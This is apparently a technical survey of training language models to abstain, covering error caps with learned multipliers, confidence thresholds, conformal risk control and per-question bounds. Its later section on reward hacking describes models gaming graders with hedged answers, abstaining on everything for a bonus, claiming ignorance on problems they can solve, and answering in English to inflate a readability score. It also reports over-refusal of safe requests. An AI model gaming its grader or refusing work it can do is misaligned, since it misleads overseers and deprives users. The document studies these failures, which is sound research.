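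Meeting the target lowered usefulness by 0.08 to 0.20 points compared with training for usefulness alone. This is a good tradeoff next to the alternatives in the table. Choosing at random between the two single-objective versions of Qwen3 4B, in the proportion that gives 0.70 compliance, would yield a usefulness of only about 0.37, against 0.64 for the constrained model.

The two single-objective runs correspond to the extremes of a fixed weight, however, and the researchers tested no weights in between. A fixed weight of 1 or 2 might have done as well as the learned one. The experiment shows that a designer can set a target and get close to it in one run, but not that a well-tuned penalty would have produced a worse model.

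The multiplier λ rose while compliance was below 0.7 and later fell to zero, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model having learned to comply without a permanent penalty. But models trained only for usefulness had compliance near 0.5, so the limit restricts what the model would otherwise do. In theory, the multiplier must then be positive at the solution. If training had continued with λ at zero, compliance would probably have drifted down until λ rose again.

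The 0.7 target also holds only for the judge used in training, DeepSeek. For Qwen3 1.7B, DeepSeek gave an average compliance score of 0.71, while GPT-4o gave 0.69, Qwen-Plus 0.58 and Claude 0.49. All four judges rated the trained model well above the untrained one, so the improvement was not specific to DeepSeek. Judges have less room to disagree on factual questions with known answers, but Wei and colleagues found that even there a change of grader could ruin training.

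A model can also apply an instruction too broadly, for instance by refusing safe requests when told to refuse dangerous ones. The researchers gave Qwen3 1.7B a system prompt with that instruction and measured how often it refused safe requests. It refused 7.6% of them before training, 8.6% after constrained training and 28.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on example responses. The usefulness objective may have discouraged needless refusals, much as rewarding correct answers should discourage needless abstention under an error cap.

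But abstention is harder in one respect, because when every response in a group abstains, their scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, whereas graded scores usually vary within a group.

### Penalties and multipliers for customer-service agents

*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) compared learned multipliers with fixed penalties on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The objective was to complete the customer's task, with limits on the length of the system prompt, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and transfers to a human. A transfer is similar to an abstention because the agent declines to finish the case itself, so the limit on transfers works like a maximum abstention rate.

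In the first experiments, the agent's weights stayed fixed while another language model repeatedly rewrote the agent's system prompt. CAPO used learned multipliers to decide which rewrites to keep. With GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 as agents, CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of model and company. Two rival methods that gave every cost a fixed weight of 1 each met every limit in one of the six combinations.

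The competing methods also searched for prompts differently, so the multipliers may not fully explain CAPO's advantage. A second version of CAPO, which learned its multipliers but used a different rule to choose which prompts to rewrite, met all the limits in only three of the six combinations.

Another experiment used GRPO with fixed penalties to train the agent itself. The loose setting used penalty weights of 1 for excess tool calls and 2.5 for transfers, and the strict setting used 2 and 4. The comparison method used learned multipliers to train a separate model that rewrote the agent's prompt up to twice per round. The table shows the share of tasks completed and whether the agent met all the limits.

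| Agent and company | Loose fixed penalties | Strict fixed penalties | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, airline | 30%, met | 15%, missed | 30%, met |
| Qwen3 8B, shop | 25%, missed | 2.5%, met | 30%, met |
| Qwen3 8B, telephone | 0%, missed | 0%, missed | 15%, met |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 15%, met | 0%, met | 25%, met |
| Qwen3 32B, shop | 30%, met | 12.5%, met | 37.5%, met |
| Qwen3 32B, telephone | 17.5%, met | 2.5%, met | 30%, met |

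With the 8B agent, each of the two fixed settings met the limits for only one company, and that company differed between settings. With the 32B agent, both settings met the limits for every company, but the strict setting left the agent almost unable to complete tasks. Fixed abstention rewards transfer just as poorly between models and question sets.

The comparison is not a clean test of fixed against learned weights, because one method changed the agent and the other changed its prompt. The researchers also tried only two fixed settings. Chance may have affected the results too. Transfers by the 8B airline agent rose from 20 to 60 per 100 conversations after the penalty on them increased from 2.5 to 4, although a higher penalty should reduce transfers.

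The test sets were small, with 20 airline tasks and 40 for each of the other companies. Some agents barely met their limits. GPT-5-mini's airline agent made 104.9% more tool calls than the reference solution, against a limit of 105%. The standard error was about 9 points, so the agent could easily have exceeded the limit on a fresh set of tasks.

Learning the multiplier did not remove the need for tuning. Dong and colleagues tried multiplier step sizes of 0.5, 2, 4 and 8 for two of the companies, and only a step size of 4 met the limits for both. But in the small-classifier test by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 step sizes worked. The results may differ because each search by Dong and colleagues lasted at most six rounds, which left few chances to correct the multipliers. Abstention training usually has hundreds of updates, so it may be less sensitive to the step size.

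Another experiment tested the effect of an overly strict limit. When the airline's limit on excess tool calls was lowered from 100% to 50%, the multiplier rose from 2.5 to its ceiling of 10, and the search never found a prompt that met the new limit. Excess tool calls ended at 92%, up from 80% under the looser limit, and transfers to a human rose from 20 to 95 per 100 conversations, far above their own limit of 35.

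## What a met constraint guarantees, and setting the rate at deployment

The statement that a model "meets an 8% error cap" can mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before.

- The best policy for the constrained problem has an error rate of at most 8%.
- The training algorithm reaches that policy, or one close to it.
- The finished model is wrong on at most 8% of new questions from the same source as the training questions.
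- The error rate stays within 8% when the questions change.

### What the duality theorems bound

The best policy meets the cap by definition, so the mathematical work goes into showing that a multiplier can find it. Strong duality ensures this over the set of all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen and colleagues bound the effect of this limitation. Let P* be the highest objective the network can reach while satisfying its constraints, and D* the lowest value of its dual function. Then

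0 ≤ D* − P* ≤ (β + B + BΛ)ν,

where β is the strength of the KL anchor and Λ is the sum of the best multipliers for slightly tightened constraints. The theorem has three assumptions:

- No reward or constraint term is larger than B in size.
- For every possible policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it, both in its response probabilities and in its KL divergence from the reference model.
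- Some setting of the weights satisfies every constraint by a margin greater than Bν.

For an error cap, B is 1. If ν were 0.02, the multiplier in the five-group example would be 1.5 and the gap could reach 2.5 × 0.02, or 5 percentage points of correct answers.

The margin condition is hard to meet. Always abstaining gives the largest possible margin, which is only 8 points under an 8% cap, so ν must be below 0.08 on a scale where two policies can differ by as much as 2. The set of all policies includes one that answers everything correctly, and a model that is right 10% of the time on some question differs from that policy by 1.8. The theorem is therefore more plausible for the restricted problem, where the policy chooses only whether to answer and the network would have to match any desired answering rate to within 4 percentage points on every question.

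The theorem compares optimal values and does not bound the error rate of the trained model. Chen and colleagues found that compliance with each rule improved during training, but for new questions they report only accuracy, not compliance rates. With their method, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 82.0% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 79.3% in their rerun of a method with hand-designed rewards.

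In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result that also covers the constraints. Their method alternates between maximising the Lagrangian over the network's weights and updating the multipliers. They bound how far the resulting policy can fall short on the objective and the constraints when the multipliers are close to their best values. The bound again depends on how well the network can represent the ideal policy, and it applies to a policy that maximises the Lagrangian, which a few gradient steps may not find. They also note that iterative methods of this kind often fail to converge. Li and colleagues prove that their optimistic updates converge, but their assumptions exclude a collapse in answering.

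### From training questions to new ones

The multiplier responds to errors on the training questions, which the model may see several times. The arithmetic models of Girgis and colleagues, for example, met their accuracy minimums in training but missed them on new problems.

Memorisation could produce a similar gap in abstention training. Suppose the model in the five-group example memorises some answers, which raises its probability of being correct on the third group from 0.60 to 0.80, but only for training questions. It can then keep training errors at 8% by answering all of the 0.95 group and seven eighths of each of the next two groups. If it answers the same share of each group on new questions, it will get 11.5% of all new questions wrong.

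A cap on the average error rate also allows accurate subjects to make up for inaccurate ones. Suppose one question in ten is about medicine, and the model has a 65% chance of answering each of these correctly. At a threshold of 0.60, the ideal policy answers them all and gets 35% wrong. If it is wrong on 5% of everything else, its overall error rate is exactly 8%, which doesn't reveal the higher error rate in medicine. If medicine later makes up half of the questions, the same model's overall error rate will be 20%.

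A designer could give each subject its own cap and multiplier. But a batch of 64 questions would contain only about six on medicine, so the measured error rate for that subject would be very noisy.

### What a test adds

Testing the finished model on fresh questions gives direct evidence of its error rate, whatever the training method. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 error-free trials in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A test with 59 error-free trials therefore supports a 5% cap at 95% confidence.

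A model that makes some errors needs a longer test. If its true rate is 4%, the usual approximation requires 1.645 standard errors to fit into the one-point gap below the cap:

n ≈ 1.645² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 1,040 trials.

A model with a measured rate of 4% needs roughly 1,350 trials to pass an exact binomial test. A model whose true rate is 4% would still fail about half the time with that many trials, because chance often pushes the measured rate above 4%. It needs about 2,700 trials for an 80% chance of passing.

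Training a model to an error cap makes it harder to certify that the model meets that cap. The best policy under an 8% cap usually has an error rate of exactly 8%, and a test at 95% confidence would pass such a model at most 5% of the time, however many questions it used. The designer could train to a 6% cap instead, which would lower the share of correct answers in the example population by 3 percentage points. By the same approximation, a test of about 380 questions could then support the claim that the error rate is at most 8%.

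These calculations assume that the test questions are independent and were not used to choose the model. If a designer tests ten models whose error rates are all exactly at the cap, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 40%.

A test result also applies only to questions like those in the test. If a second 0.60 group replaces the easiest one in the example, the policy that was wrong on 8% of questions is now wrong on 10%. The multiplier cannot correct this, because it stopped changing when training ended.

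### Reporting confidence and choosing the threshold later

In the rival design, the model answers every question during training and attaches a confidence to each answer. At deployment, separate software withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The designer chooses the threshold using held-out questions, which have known answers and were not part of training. For an 8% cap on errors, the designer ranks the model's answers to these questions by confidence and accepts them from the top until the accepted errors reach 8% of all the held-out questions.

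Changing the cap to 3% requires moving the threshold but no retraining. In the example population, the model would then answer the 0.95 group and half of the 0.80 group, and be correct on 27% of all questions.

Training needs a reward that makes the reported confidence accurate. The usual choice is a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives its highest average score only when the report equals the true probability. Che and colleagues use the Brier score in the form

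1 − (Y − c)²,

where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the expected score is 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. The reward for Deliberative Searcher, by contrast, gave the model no reason to report anything between the extremes.

By itself, however, the Brier score can reward lower accuracy. A model that is right with probability q, and reports q as its confidence, scores 1 − q(1 − q) on average. This is 0.76 at q = 0.40, 0.91 at q = 0.10 and 1 at q = 0. On a question it gets right 40% of the time, the model would therefore score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Becoming more accurate raises the score only when q is above 0.5.

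Che and colleagues repair this by adding a reward of α for a correct answer. With accurate confidence reports, the expected score then changes with q at the rate α − 1 + 2q, which is positive for every q when α is greater than 1. At α = 1 the rate is zero when q = 0, so the reward initially does nothing to improve answers the model always gets wrong. At α = 2, the value in their experiments, an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores 1.56 on average, compared with 1 for a deliberately wrong answer.

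This design avoids blanket abstention because the model cannot abstain during training. Every answer earns a score that depends on whether it is correct, and training still pushes the report strongly when c is near zero and q is not. A proper scoring rule alone does not ensure this. When Che and colleagues gave every report below the threshold the same score, the rule was still proper, but the learned confidence settled at the threshold and the results got slightly worse.

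In the simulations where models trained to abstain ended up answering nothing, models trained to report confidence answered 3.4%, 24.6% or 44.2% of questions after thresholding, depending on the quality of the internal signal. These rates were close to those of the best policies.

They also tested the repair on the question mixture that had caused language models to collapse. Across three runs of the 1.5B model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the mean squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. If those figures cover the same questions, reporting 69% confidence every time would have given an error of 0.21, so the drop in error may come more from higher accuracy than from better telling right answers from wrong ones. A single run of the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05.

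In both cases the confidence came from a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal state after it read the question. Che and colleagues did not test confidence stated in words, and they cite evidence that it is more closely related to how committed a model is to its answer than to whether the answer is correct.

### Letting the user set the risk level

Some applications need the threshold to vary between users. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a model that answers only when its confidence is at least t, a threshold the user sets. They call this behavioural calibration.

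Their most direct method put a random t in each training prompt and penalized each error by t/(1 − t). It failed when they trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems. The value of t had little effect on how often the model abstained, and it abstained too often even at t = 0.

They had more success with reported confidence. They derive the reward by applying every threshold t from 0 to 1 to a reported confidence p and averaging the results. At each t, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering is worthwhile when q exceeds t. The average is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. Apart from a constant, this is the Brier score plus a correctness reward with α = 1, the borderline case in Che and colleagues' analysis.

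On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% for a version trained only for correctness. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the other version. Its confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the other version.

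The same model did much worse on SimpleQA's factual questions, which were unlike its training problems. It got 5.8% right and had a calibration error of 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions. Because so few of its answers were correct, it would have answered at least 40% of all questions wrongly, and nearly 90% or more of the answers it gave would have been wrong. Its confidence still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, which would help a designer choose a new threshold using held-out factual questions.

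A later project did train a model to follow a target in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* attributes the earlier failure to GRPO dividing by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty unless a group contains all three outcomes. Such groups were rare in its training runs and became rarer as training continued.

The researchers therefore left out the division. Without it, high targets would dominate the updates, because the penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)ᵇ and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This common factor changes the size of the updates but leaves the answering threshold at p.

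Raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. This counts against the argument of Mohamadi and colleagues that one model lacks the capacity to handle every error penalty. However, putting a target in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will meet it, since accuracy fell about 9 points short of the 90% target.

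### Training for accuracy, then selecting

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that abstention training gives up control of coverage (the share of questions answered) while doing little to improve the choice of which answers to withhold. They reran Wei and colleagues' training method with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, using three models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the rewards. In Wei and colleagues' own experiments on CRAG, however, the same three rewards moved abstention from 15% to 34%. Even so, each trained model has a fixed coverage on a given set of questions.

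Their alternative, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), trains the model with GRPO on a right-or-wrong reward. A separate confidence estimator then scores each answer, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. One estimator, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Another is a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state.

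To find out where the benefit of abstention training comes from, they split selective risk at coverage c into

r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D.

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the answers given, and D is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. D averaged 84.3% for the abstention-trained models and 84.6% for the starting models with semantic entropy. It was 59.5% with a cruder estimator based on the probability of the answer's wording. The abstention-trained models therefore chose which questions to decline about as well as a good external estimator did, and their remaining advantage came from better answers.

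At matched coverage, TAPS with a probe averaged 1.5 points lower selective risk than Wei and colleagues' method and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where the difference was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, its overall advantage shrank to 0.2 points.

TAPS performs about as well as the strongest abstention-trained method in these tests, and its main advantage is adjustable coverage. It depends on a good estimator, and accuracy training can weaken the signals that some estimators use. For Llama, semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a probe refitted after training held up better. The comparisons covered only factual questions answered without documents, and none included a learned multiplier.

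### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that produces 8% errors on held-out questions may produce more on new ones by chance. Conformal methods allow for this. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains, conformal risk control bounds the expected value of a monotone loss, which here means one that can only fall as the threshold rises. The error rate qualifies, because a higher threshold can only remove wrong answers. With n held-out questions, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

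(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

For an 8% cap and 500 held-out questions, this allows 39 wrong answers, one fewer than the cap itself would.

This guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still lead to a threshold with more than 8% errors. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) contrasts this with the learn-then-test framework, which limits the probability of such an outcome. A designer who wants 95% confidence could test thresholds from the strictest downwards and use the last one before the number of wrong answers first exceeds 29 out of 500.

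Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, needs different treatment because raising the threshold can increase it, for example when the newly withheld answer is correct. One method, COIN, places an upper confidence bound on this rate.

All these guarantees assume that the held-out and future questions come from the same source. They hold even if the confidence estimates are poor, but poor estimates reduce the number of useful answers. If confidence carried no information about correctness, the example model could answer only a random 19% of questions under an 8% cap. It would answer 11% of all questions correctly, compared with 39.5% under the best policy.

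Some abstention is unavoidable even with perfect estimates. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a proof that if a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the limit α on selective risk is below μ, any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. For the example population and a 15% limit, this minimum is 33%. Reaching it would require knowing exactly which answers are wrong. The best policy in the example, which uses only each question's q, abstains on 56%.

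Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, guarantee both a minimum probability of answering and a minimum probability of being correct. A useful minimum on answering would rule out abstaining on every question. In their experiments, 75% of the answers given were correct.

A conformal guarantee also covers only errors as defined by the held-out labels. If some wrong answers are labeled correct, the true error rate can exceed the certified one. The guarantee no longer holds when the source of the questions changes. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its threshold on held-out data without claiming conformal validity.

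### A bound for each question

Because conformal risk control bounds an average over questions, it can hide a weak subject just as a training cap can. The per-question limit proposed by Mohandas avoids this. The system samples responses to a question one at a time, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After n samples, the true error rate lies within

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

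of the measured rate, with probability at least 1 − δ for all n at once. The system can therefore stop as soon as the whole range falls on one side of the limit. If the error rate is provably within the limit, the system returns one more response, and otherwise it abstains.

This method needs no held-out data, but it needs independent samples and a reliable verifier. It is also expensive. At 95% confidence, certifying an error rate of at most 5% would take about 1,220 error-free responses to a single question. (The 59 trials in the earlier calculation are enough only when the designer fixes their number in advance.)

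Mohandas tested Llama 3.3 70B with a much looser limit of 40%. The system accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, with no errors among the accepted responses. But the formula requires at least 17 error-free samples to certify a 40% limit, and the paper reports an average of 9.3 samples for the easy questions. The experiments cannot have used the formula as published, so they are weak evidence for its guarantee.

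### When users or questions are adversarial

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption that questions come from a fixed source. An adversary may choose each question after seeing all previous interactions, though not the system's current choice. The system learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer.

For every question, the system draws a threshold at random from a list, favouring those that have worked well so far, and answers if its confidence is at least that high. The feedback then updates many thresholds at once. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.7, for example, any threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same answer and feedback. With 100 thresholds on the list, updating many at once makes the guarantee roughly ten times tighter than updating one at a time.

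Lee and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers beyond what the selective-risk limit allows grows no faster than a multiple of √T, where T is the number of questions. If the bound were exactly √T, there could be 10 excess errors after 100 questions and 100 after 10,000, so the maximum excess per question would fall from 10 percentage points to 1. They state that strict control is generally impossible in this setting. An adversary can suddenly make a reliable confidence score useless, and the system can detect the change only by giving wrong answers.

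The feedback also defines what counts as an error. If users approve of fluent but false answers, the method will keep the thumbs-down rate within its limit while the true error rate exceeds that limit.

### A trained cap compared with a threshold

| | Error cap in training | Threshold on reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the target | Retrain the model | Move the threshold |
| Cost in use | Can decline without writing an answer | Writes every answer, then estimates its confidence |
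| Guarantee on new questions | None without a separate test | Average error rate, if a conformal method sets the threshold |
| Weak confidence signals | Fewer correct answers, and a risk of blanket abstention | Fewer correct answers |

Both designs depend on the model having some internal signal that an answer is wrong. With a trained cap, the model has to learn to act on that signal, while a designer who uses a threshold can measure how good the signal is and replace the estimator if it is poor.

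A trained cap does have practical advantages. The model can decline early, which saves computation on long tasks, and it will still abstain when someone runs it without the surrounding software. A designer can also add a threshold to a model trained under a cap, but this can only lower its coverage, because the model has already declined some questions.

The same 500 fresh questions could certify either system, so the guarantees differ less than they seem to. The questions are more useful with a threshold, though, because the designer can use those same questions to find a setting that meets the cap. If a model trained under a cap makes too many errors on them, the designer has to retrain it and find new questions for the next test.

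## Whether constraints resist reward hacking

Error caps, tuned bonuses and confidence thresholds all depend on a grader's count of correct answers, errors and abstentions. Reward hacking happens when training raises the graded score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *MO-GRPO* as overfitting to a misspecified reward and so failing at the intended objective.

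Two other failures can leave a designer with an equally useless model. In an optimisation failure, the reward is sound but training doesn't find the policy that would earn the most. The collapse that Che and colleagues studied is an optimisation failure, because they trained on exactly the score they wanted the deployed model to maximise. The other failure is a badly chosen target, where training achieves what the designer specified but the result isn't what they wanted. In the five-group example, for instance, a 1% error cap allows only 19% correct answers, even though the grader has made no mistakes. Better training methods help with an optimisation failure, but they tend to make reward hacking worse, because a stronger optimiser finds more of the grader's mistakes.

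### What a fixed bonus invites

A grader can compare an answer with a reference, but it gives the abstention bonus for "I don't know" without checking whether that is true, so a model can earn the bonus without trying the question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, a bonus of 0.3 was enough to make Granite abstain on every question.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study rewards of this kind, where one response earns a guaranteed reward and another earns a larger one only if a checker accepts it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, with an error penalty and no abstention bonus. The model initially got 70% of the problems it answered right, so answering everything would earn zero reward on average at a penalty of about 2.3. At a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs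 answering at most 3% of the test problems. In the single run at a penalty of about 3, it kept answering.

The model was saying it didn't know the answers to problems it could mostly solve. But with a penalty of 9, it should answer only when it is at least 90% certain, so the target accounts for much of the problem.

Hedged answers are a clearer case of hacking. Suppose a judge grades "possibly Paris, but I can't be sure" as correct when Paris is right and as an abstention when it is wrong. With an error penalty of 1 and a bonus of 0.3, the average rewards are as follows.

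| Correctness probability q | Answer | Abstain | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

Hedging is the better strategy for the model whenever q is below 1. *KARL* encountered this problem in practice and switched to detecting abstentions by matching set phrases. Che and colleagues limit their claims about scoring rules to cases where a program does the grading, because a judge that sometimes credits hedged text weakens those rules.

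A bonus also weakens the incentive to learn. With the same rewards, the best a model can earn on a question is the larger of 0.3 and 2q − 1, so raising q earns nothing extra until q passes the answering threshold of 0.65. Raising q from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the best available reward by only 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.4. If the model had to answer, the same progress would increase its reward by 0.6, from −0.2 to 0.4.

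A learned error penalty also has a range where greater accuracy doesn't raise the reward. At λ = 1.5, the best available reward is zero until accuracy q reaches 0.6, and it is 0.25 at q = 0.7. But a learned multiplier can start at λ = 0, where every gain in accuracy raises the reward by the same amount.

Bottman and Oblomkov found evidence that this order matters, using logic problems in which a model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts. They rewarded the model for answering "it follows" even without a valid proof. Answering "it does not follow" earned a larger reward, but only with a list of derivable facts that a checker accepted. In control runs, they rewarded these lists at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improving the lists earned nothing extra. They compared nine pairs of checked and control runs in which "it follows" initially earned more on average.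 All nine control runs collapsed into giving that answer. Five of the nine checked runs first drifted the same way but recovered and ended mostly honest, and two ended in between. Honesty recovered when the model's lists improved before it stopped producing them.

In another experiment, a model was first rewarded only for checked work, then switched to a reward that had favoured the unchecked claim before this training. Over the 160 steps after the switch, it gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in all three seeds. Models trained under the second reward from the start fell to giving it 4–15% of the time. A multiplier that rises slowly from zero follows a similar schedule, though none of these experiments used one.

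### Pressure that stops at a target

A fixed bonus keeps pushing a model towards a behaviour even after the model has reached the intended level. Bottman and Oblomkov also rewarded two code models for finding bugs that a checker could confirm. When reporting a bug in a faulty program earned twice as much reward on average as calling that program correct, the models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps. When it earned three times as much, they recognised only 45% and 52%, down from 80% and 74% before training, and called most of the others buggy. A constraint can avoid this because its multiplier falls once the model meets the target.

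The case for using constraints this way came from research on reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human raters and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. Optimising too far against the proxy lowered the score from the gold-standard model. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

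Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, proposed stopping at the turning point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely its wording matched the line a person had written, and another checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity.

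When they maximised either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points, and they had to estimate that pair from several runs.

They then made staying close to the original model the objective and gave each reward a constraint with a learned multiplier. One version required each reward to reach at least its proxy point. The other required each reward to equal its proxy point, and its multiplier could turn negative to push an excessive reward back down. Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights when every method had the same number of tuning runs. The equality version did slightly better than the other, and it also held up better than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

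The version with minimums drifted past the proxy point for intent, which may explain why it finished slightly worse. A measure can still rise after the pressure on it is removed if something else in training increases it. A version that maximised both rewards under upper limits stayed within those limits but did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability.

The method also depends on choosing good thresholds. Setting them 10% too high or too low hurt performance. The researchers found a way to search for them during a single run, but every version still needed some access to the true evaluation, which was in short supply.

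An error cap adopts only part of this design, because it sets a target for graded errors but maximises graded correct answers without limit. Training therefore never stops pushing the model towards answers that the grader will mark correct.

### Later evidence

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Evidently, a policy can drift between responses that the proxy scores alike but the gold model scores differently. They also saw the instability typical of Lagrangian methods.

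Dai and colleagues attribute this to training, which leads the policy to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. The proxy agreed with the gold model in 76% of comparisons on familiar responses, but in only 58% on unfamiliar ones, not far above chance. They ran the constrained method as a baseline for their own method, which steers the policy away from unfamiliar responses, so the constrained method's designers might have got better results from it. Still, the result undermines the hope that a proxy score will remain a reliable measure if it is held steady.

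Ichihara and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO. When a designer adds several rewards together, the one that varies most dominates the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately, which makes both correlations 0.71. In one test, they trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the resulting translations with the starting model's.

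| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually Japanese altogether. One of its translations was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

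MO-GRPO reduced the hacking without a constraint, so constraints are not the only defence. But it changed the balance between the rewards and did not fix the flaw in the readability scorer. Similarly, normalising each reward separately would not make a judge that accepts hedged answers any harder to exploit.

### How a cap can reward fooling the grader

At any moment during constrained training, the policy is still maximising a weighted reward, as it would under a fixed penalty. A wrong answer scores 1 if the grader accepts it and −λ if the grader catches it, so fooling the grader raises the reward by 1 + λ, which is 2.5 at λ = 1.5 and 11 at λ = 10. If the model cannot reach its target, λ keeps rising, and the incentive to fool the grader rises with it.

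A ceiling on λ limits this pressure. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above its threshold. The pressure stops at the threshold, as it does with a multiplier, and cannot grow without limit. But the designer again has to choose the size of the penalty.

A model can get around an error cap entirely by hedging. If the judge never counts a hedged response as an error, the example model can hedge on every question and score 57% correct and 0% wrong. This meets any cap, so λ stays at zero.

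If an honest grader misses 20% of errors, a measured error rate of 5% means a true rate of 5/0.8, or 6.25%, and a model trained to an 8% cap is actually wrong on 10% of questions. This assumes that the misses are random. If the grader always misses one kind of error, training favours that kind, and a higher λ strengthens the effect.

False alarms distort the result in the other direction. Suppose the grader catches every error but also marks 10% of correct answers wrong. Under an 8% cap, the example model could answer only about 38% of questions, down from 47.5%. Its true error rate would be about 4.6%, so it would withhold many answers that the cap should allow.

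Models can exploit other constraints even when every answer is graded correctly. If a model must abstain on at least 40% of questions, it does best by declining the two hardest groups in the example, which leaves 47% of all questions answered correctly and 13% answered wrongly. Declining the two easiest groups also satisfies the constraint, but leaves 22% correct and 38% wrong. Only the objective rewards the better choice, and the model can make that choice reliably only if it can tell the groups apart.

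A target for matching confidence to correctness has a worse loophole, because a model can meet it perfectly by answering every question wrongly and always reporting doubt. With a large enough multiplier, the reward for Deliberative Searcher would score such answers above correct but doubtful ones, and a plain Brier score can do the same on hard questions.

### Testing whether an abstention is honest

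When a model abstains, the most direct test is to block the refusal, sample answers to the same question and grade them. If the share of correct answers exceeds the answering threshold, the model should have answered. Che and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question this way. At their threshold of 0.82, about 220 had to be correct to show with 95% confidence that the model should have answered.

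A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may never have been able to produce the answer, or training may have damaged that ability. The tester should therefore also test the starting model. With reasoning models, the tester has to force the attempt before the reasoning begins, because a model that has already abstained may not have done the reasoning that a good answer needs.

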